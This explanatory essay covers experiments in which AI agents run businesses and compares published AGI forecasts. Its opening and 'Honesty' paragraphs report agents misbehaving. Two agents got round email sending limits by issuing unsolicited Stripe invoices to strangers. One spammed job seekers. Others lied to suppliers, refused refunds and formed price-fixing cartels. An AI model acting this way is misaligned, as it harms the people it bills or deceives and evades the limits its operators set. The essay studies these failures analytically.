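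Qwen 3.8 offered to check public software projects for faults. When its email provider limited how much it could send, it began using the payment company Stripe, which emails every invoice to the recipient. It sent 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, to strangers who had ordered nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and advertised a CV-writing service to them so persistently that one complained in public. It also sent $81 in invoices to get around its own email limit. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents early and cancelled the invoices.

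The lack of revenue is weak evidence about what the agents were selling. If an ordinary web shop sells to 2 percent of its visitors, the chance that none of 11 visitors buys anything is 0.98¹¹, or about 80 percent. The agents failed earlier, because hardly anyone saw what they offered.

These runs are weak evidence about how well AI could run a company over a longer period. Each model had one attempt, and few people could start a business and find paying customers in three days. The instruction also encouraged the agents to make money quickly, without specifying what was off limits. The small company that ran the experiment reported it under headlines designed to attract readers, but it published the complete records of the seven-agent run, so others can check them. The vague instruction only partly excuses the invoices, since a human employee told to make as much money as possible would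 know not to bill strangers.

In December 2026, Andon Labs published a similar test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models think of their own businesses and run them with real money. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries, 15 businesses started with $1,000 each, and all had lost money after 77 hours. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model to sell anything. Its businesses took in $698 in total but lost an average of $203 each.

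Andon Labs' own page supports part of this account. The first five businesses it lists lost $177, $95, $104, $503 and $134. Their average loss is also $203, so they are probably Fable 5.2's. Together they made 11 sales, and their offers included same-day funeral programmes and messages from Santa. According to SnipVote, GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses lost only $89 on average because they bought no advertising and sold nothing. If models are ranked by smallest loss, an agent that spends nothing would rank above all of them.

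### What the businesses lost and what the models cost

Headlines about these experiments often combine the business's loss with the cost of running the model. GPT-5.6 Sol "lost $447", but the business's cash fell by only $99.50. The remaining $347.50 presumably paid mostly for the model, which read 321 million tokens in a day. In the seven-agent run, the businesses spent about $360 in total, while the models cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent. An agent that had doubled its $300 would therefore still have cost its owner money.

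This may reflect how the agents worked more than the price of running a company with AI. Fable 5's best run on CEO-Bench cost $265 for 500 simulated days, or 53 cents a day, compared with about $133 a day for each agent in the 72-hour experiment. The CEO-Bench agent plans a week at a time and reads its information from tidy tables. The agents in the 72-hour experiment had to operate web browsers and kept retrying actions that websites blocked. An established company with orderly records should be much cheaper for an agent to run than a new one that has to get past bot detectors.

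### Which failures are shrinking

**Memory and coherence** have improved the most. The agent that closed its vending business in early 2025 had lost track of what was happening, while the leading models of 2026 can run the simulated machine profitably for a year. Longer runs are partly due to the harness. Chen and colleagues found that two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, could not manage the agent's context reliably for 500 days. They wrote their own harness, which clears the agent's history at the start of every simulated week but keeps a file of the agent's notes.

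**Strategy** has improved mainly with newer models. In the same CEO-Bench harness, the best result rose from $70,620 for Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol's best result was also far above GPT-5.5's, but each went bankrupt in two runs out of three, so better strategies haven't made the models dependable. A poor harness can also lower a model's performance. Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex acted less often and earned less than in the simple CEO-Bench harness. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was these coding products' instructions, which are written for software work. Anthropic changed both the model and the harness in Project Vend, so their effects can't be separated there.

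**Finding customers** has improved least, and the simulations leave out much of the problem. A vending machine has passers-by, and advertising in CEO-Bench reliably brings in prospective customers. Websites often block agents because they are agents, so some of this failure comes from being denied access. For example, the founder of a patients' forum allowed Saul to advertise the GutCheck app there, but an automated check stopped Saul from posting, and the founder had to post for it. Fable 5.2's 11 sales suggest some progress since August, though its businesses also started with more than three times as much money.

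**Honesty** has not steadily improved in newer models. Sam Altman, citing Andon Labs, said that Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds in a competitive version of Vending-Bench, as Opus 4.6 had, while GPT-5.5 won without such tactics. His remarks, relayed in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), favour his own company's product. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. According to Distill Intelligence, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

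A harness can restrict dishonest behaviour, for example by requiring a person to approve every invoice. But Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5 tried to get around the limit on emails. A harness that blocks individual actions will therefore miss some workarounds, and more capable models will probably find more of them.

**Inactivity** is harder to judge. Almost every agent in the 72-hour run spent most of its time asleep, and Meta's Muse once slept for more than 40 hours. A harness could wake the agent more often, but that helps only if the agent has something useful to do. In the short real-money trials, none of the 23 agent-run businesses made more profit than it would have by spending nothing. But inactivity is bad for a company that has to grow to survive, so a longer test would show whether an agent was being patient or had run out of ideas.

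### What a fair test of level five would specify

None of these experiments can establish that an AI has reached level five. The simulations are long enough but leave out most of the outside world, and the real businesses were either very short-lived or heavily supported. A fair test would settle at least the following details before it began:

| Detail | Why it matters | A possible choice |
|---|---|---|
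| Size and type of firm | A kiosk and a carmaker need different abilities | An online retailer with the work of 20 employees |
| Duration | Bad decisions can take months to show | Three years, including the loss of a main supplier |
| Human decisions | Enough help would let a weak agent pass | People sign documents and do physical work but give no advice, and testers record every exception |
| Starting assets | Money and existing customers can hide poor management | The same cash, stock, customers and suppliers for every firm |
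| Comparison | Many human-run firms fail too | Experienced managers running matching firms |
| Repeated trials | One success may be luck | Enough firms to measure a difference in survival |
| Measure of success | Final cash rewards closing down | Value as a continuing business, after fines, refunds and model costs |

The testers would also have to decide whether the human managers may use AI. The test measures whether people still add anything if the managers may use it, and whether AI can replace the way companies worked before if they may not. A report that "AI matched human managers" would mean very different things in the two cases.

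Repeated trials would be the expensive part. Suppose 80 percent of the human-run firms survive for three years and 60 percent of the AI-run firms do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the testers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.8 · 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 78

firms of each kind. At $100,000 each, the amount that Luna received, 156 firms would need $15.6 million, and retailers with the work of 20 employees would need far more. Testers could reduce the cost by running most of the trials in a simulation and using a few real firms to check that it predicts what happens outside.

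Three years is also long enough that the developer would probably replace the model several times, so a test of only one model would describe a system that nobody used any more. Letting the firm upgrade its model, as a real company would, keeps the result relevant. The test would then be of a company run by successive AI models. Its rules would have to specify who chooses the upgrades, because upgrading the model amounts to replacing the chief executive, which is usually one of a board's most important decisions.

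## Surveys and forecasts, and how wording moves the date

A three-year test of an AI-run company that began today would end after several of the dates forecasters now give for AGI. Published dates for some form of human-level AI range from 2027 to 2116. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from asking people different questions.

### Researchers' doubts about scaling

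In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of its community. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose AI with a physical body, so the 76 percent may come from fewer than 475 people. If only 150 people answered the question on scaling, the sampling error would be about 7 points either way, which still leaves a clear majority. People with strong doubts about scaling may also have been more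 eager to answer, and that bias is harder to correct for.

It is also unclear which sense of scaling the respondents had in mind. TechSpot described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, which is the narrow sense. Someone could think this won't work and still expect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to lead to AGI. But the question covered current AI approaches in general, and other answers suggest that many respondents had deeper doubts. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. According to The Decoder, the report also listed continual learning and long-term planning among the things current systems lacked.

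Even on the broad reading, "current approaches" meant those of late 2024 or early 2025, when o1 was new. It is hard to say how respondents would classify a late-2026 system that writes a proof with a neural network and checks it in Lean, which is symbolic software. The question would be more informative if AAAI asked it again and listed the methods that count as current.

### Every task and every occupation

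In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning all occupations.

These sound like the same achievement. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. More generally, if A cannot happen without B, then

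P(B by year t) ≥ P(A by year t) for every t,

and the median date for B cannot be later than the median date for A. The researchers' answers break this rule by 69 years.

The two forecasts may contradict each other because "every task" is abstract, whereas "all occupations" makes people think of surgeons, judges and chief executives, and then give a date for whichever seems hardest to automate. This seems likelier than the explanation from Sarma and colleagues, that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as ability. Companies can take decades to adopt a technology, so their explanation would remove the contradiction, but AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases.

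Smaller changes of wording matter too. A survey can ask for the year by which machines have a 50 percent chance of reaching a milestone, or for the chance that they reach it within 20 years. Someone with a fully worked-out forecast would give matching answers, but most people don't have one. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can move the date by 10 to 15 years even if the definition stays the same. For comparison, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys the median for "every task" moved 13 years earlier, and the median for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Dates this unstable are much better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when anything will happen, and even the 2023 dates are now three years old.

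### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and both specify what would count. For the easier one, about "weakly general" AI, a single system has to meet four criteria, which Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets out under the question's earlier title:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for convincing chatbots.
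- It scores at least 90 percent on a set of Winograd questions, which test common sense by asking what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It has to work from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

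The harder question is about the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the question's criteria, describes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio. The question also requires robotic abilities.

On July 26, 2026, Metaculus showed a median of August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the strong one. The strong version's date is about four years later because it demands more. Surprisingly, the weak version's median moved 16 months later during a year of very rapid progress. It had been April 2027 in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

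Much of this comes from time passing. In August 2025 forecasters put a 25 percent chance on a qualifying system appearing before January 9, 2026, and a 75 percent chance on one appearing before June 5, 2030. By July 2026 the early dates had passed without one. If forecasters had learned only that, and had spread their probability evenly between the published points, the median would have moved to about July 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so they had probably become more optimistic about the remaining dates.

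The question may also remain unresolved because of its criteria. A developer that trains a model on much of the internet will struggle to show that the model saw fewer than ten SAT exams, and has little commercial reason to try. A system could be far more capable than the question's writers imagined in 2020 and still not meet the criteria.

The choice of average also affects the date. Manifold's market gives a mean of 2036 for the strong version, while Metaculus reports a median. Suppose four forecasters say 2028, 2031, 2033 and 2060. Their median is 2032, but the 2060 forecast raises their mean to 2038. The two sites may therefore disagree less than their dates suggest.

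### A definition with a high bar

The Forecasting Research Institute gets much later dates from its panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute's survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts' median date was 2050.

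This is a much higher bar than the median skilled adult in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*. The cost limit could also delay the date, since an AI that did the work brilliantly at six times the price would not qualify. But the price of a given ability has fallen quickly, so the delay would probably be short.

The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that headlines tend to omit. The panel's median probability for that was 80 percent. A forecaster who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. Their overall probability would reach 50 percent later, when the conditional probability reached 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent.

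Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026. The last of its nine predictions for the next 12 months was "AGI 2027", and it didn't define AGI. Benaich grades his predictions every year, which is unusual and admirable. He counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But nobody can grade this one fairly, because it had already come true by Jensen Huang's definition when Benaich made it, while the institute's panel would probably reject a system that most people were happy to call AGI.

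### Two forecasts from Google DeepMind

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has for years predicted AGI by about 2028. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he defined it as a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do". He now calls this "minimal AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. It would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

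Legg's proposed test has two stages. The system first has to pass tests of all the cognitive tasks that people typically do. Teams of people with full access to the details of the system then spend months looking for a weak point, and the system passes only if they don't find one. The second stage makes "minimal" AGI harder to reach than the name suggests. Astra would fail the test if Toby Walsh is right that it can't do some things that are trivial for an eight-year-old.

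In September 2026 Legg was still comfortable with a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. After November's scientific results, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised the figure to 65 percent. That report refers only to AGI, but the new figure is presumably also for minimal AGI.

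Moving from 50 to 65 percent raises the odds from 1 to about 1.9, a moderate change that seems right if the November results prompted it. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is beyond what people typically do, so it is stronger evidence about full AGI than about minimal AGI, which depends more on ordinary abilities such as remembering last week's work.

"By 2028" is ambiguous as well. It could mean before 2028 begins or before it ends, 13 or 25 months after the start of December 2026. If Legg means the end of the year, and the chance of arrival is the same every month, then the chance before 2028 begins is

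1 − 0.35^(13/25) ≈ 42 percent.

Someone who repeats the forecast as "65 percent before 2028" could therefore overstate it by more than 20 points.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the same laboratory, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years. CNA reports that Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That sounds more like Legg's *full* AGI than his minimal AGI, so Hassabis may be forecasting an earlier arrival than Legg, even though they appear to agree. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, Legg's interval would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, two to six years after Hassabis's dates.

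Hassabis also thinks continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning remain unsolved, and he gives even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. He still expects AGI within about three years. The AAAI respondents who doubted scaling could likewise expect AGI soon without contradicting themselves.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. It defines two of them by what an AI company would prefer:

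- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

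The first two milestones compare AI alone with people alone, so AI could reach them while people are still very useful. Suppose a company's engineers would produce 100 units of software without AI, the AI would produce 110 without engineers, and together they produce 300. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder. But it would still lose almost two-thirds of its output if it fired the engineers.

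In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030.

The main reason was METR's report from inside Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model, the chance of a pace that high by November had been less than 4 percent.

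Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| AI's share of research and development at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

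The methods agree quite closely, but they rely heavily on recent data from one company, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The full model is sensitive to individual observations. When the group also required its runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because this meant the AI's contribution was growing more slowly than in most of the earlier runs.

Mowshowitz thinks the AI researcher is slightly less than 50 percent likely in 2027. Naam rejects the forecasts more firmly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that such extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of the real-world research tasks that AI can complete.

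These forecasts are conditional too, since they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance without a slowdown, and a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would prevent arrival in 2027, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. A slowdown could well happen, because Dario Amodei had called in September for companies to slow the release of their most advanced models.

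### Matching the definitions first

It makes sense to match the definitions in forecasts before comparing their dates. The table lists the targets roughly from least to most demanding.

| Forecast | What the AI has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass four specific tests | Median August 2028 |
| Legg, late 2026 | What most people can typically do | 65 percent by 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Outperform a top-tenth professional at 90 percent of non-physical work | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
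| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Outperform top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028, without a slowdown |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |

The first two forecasts are consistent with the institute's 2050 forecast because they concern different achievements. But wording can't explain the gap between the institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. An AI that outperformed top experts at virtually all tasks would also meet the institute's definition, unless it cost too much. Anyone who gives the more demanding target a 50 percent chance before 2028 must therefore give the easier one nearly as high a chance, yet the panel's median is more than two decades later. Some of the gap may exist because the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

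Past accuracy favours the earlier dates, at least in the short run. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts were closer but still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between six and 18. The result supports Todd's earlier argument for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he also counts his own forecasts as too slow. Unexpectedly fast progress will always make the most optimistic forecasters look better, but it doesn't show that they will be right about AGI, for which forecasters have no track record yet.

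None of these forecasts is about an AI-run company. The closest are forecasts of when AI could automate all white-collar work, which includes management, and when it could automate every occupation. Both are about what AI is able to do, whereas a forecast about an AI-run company would probably require that an AI had already run one for some time. For example, an AI would have to take over a company by the end of 2027 to have run it for three years by the end of 2030.
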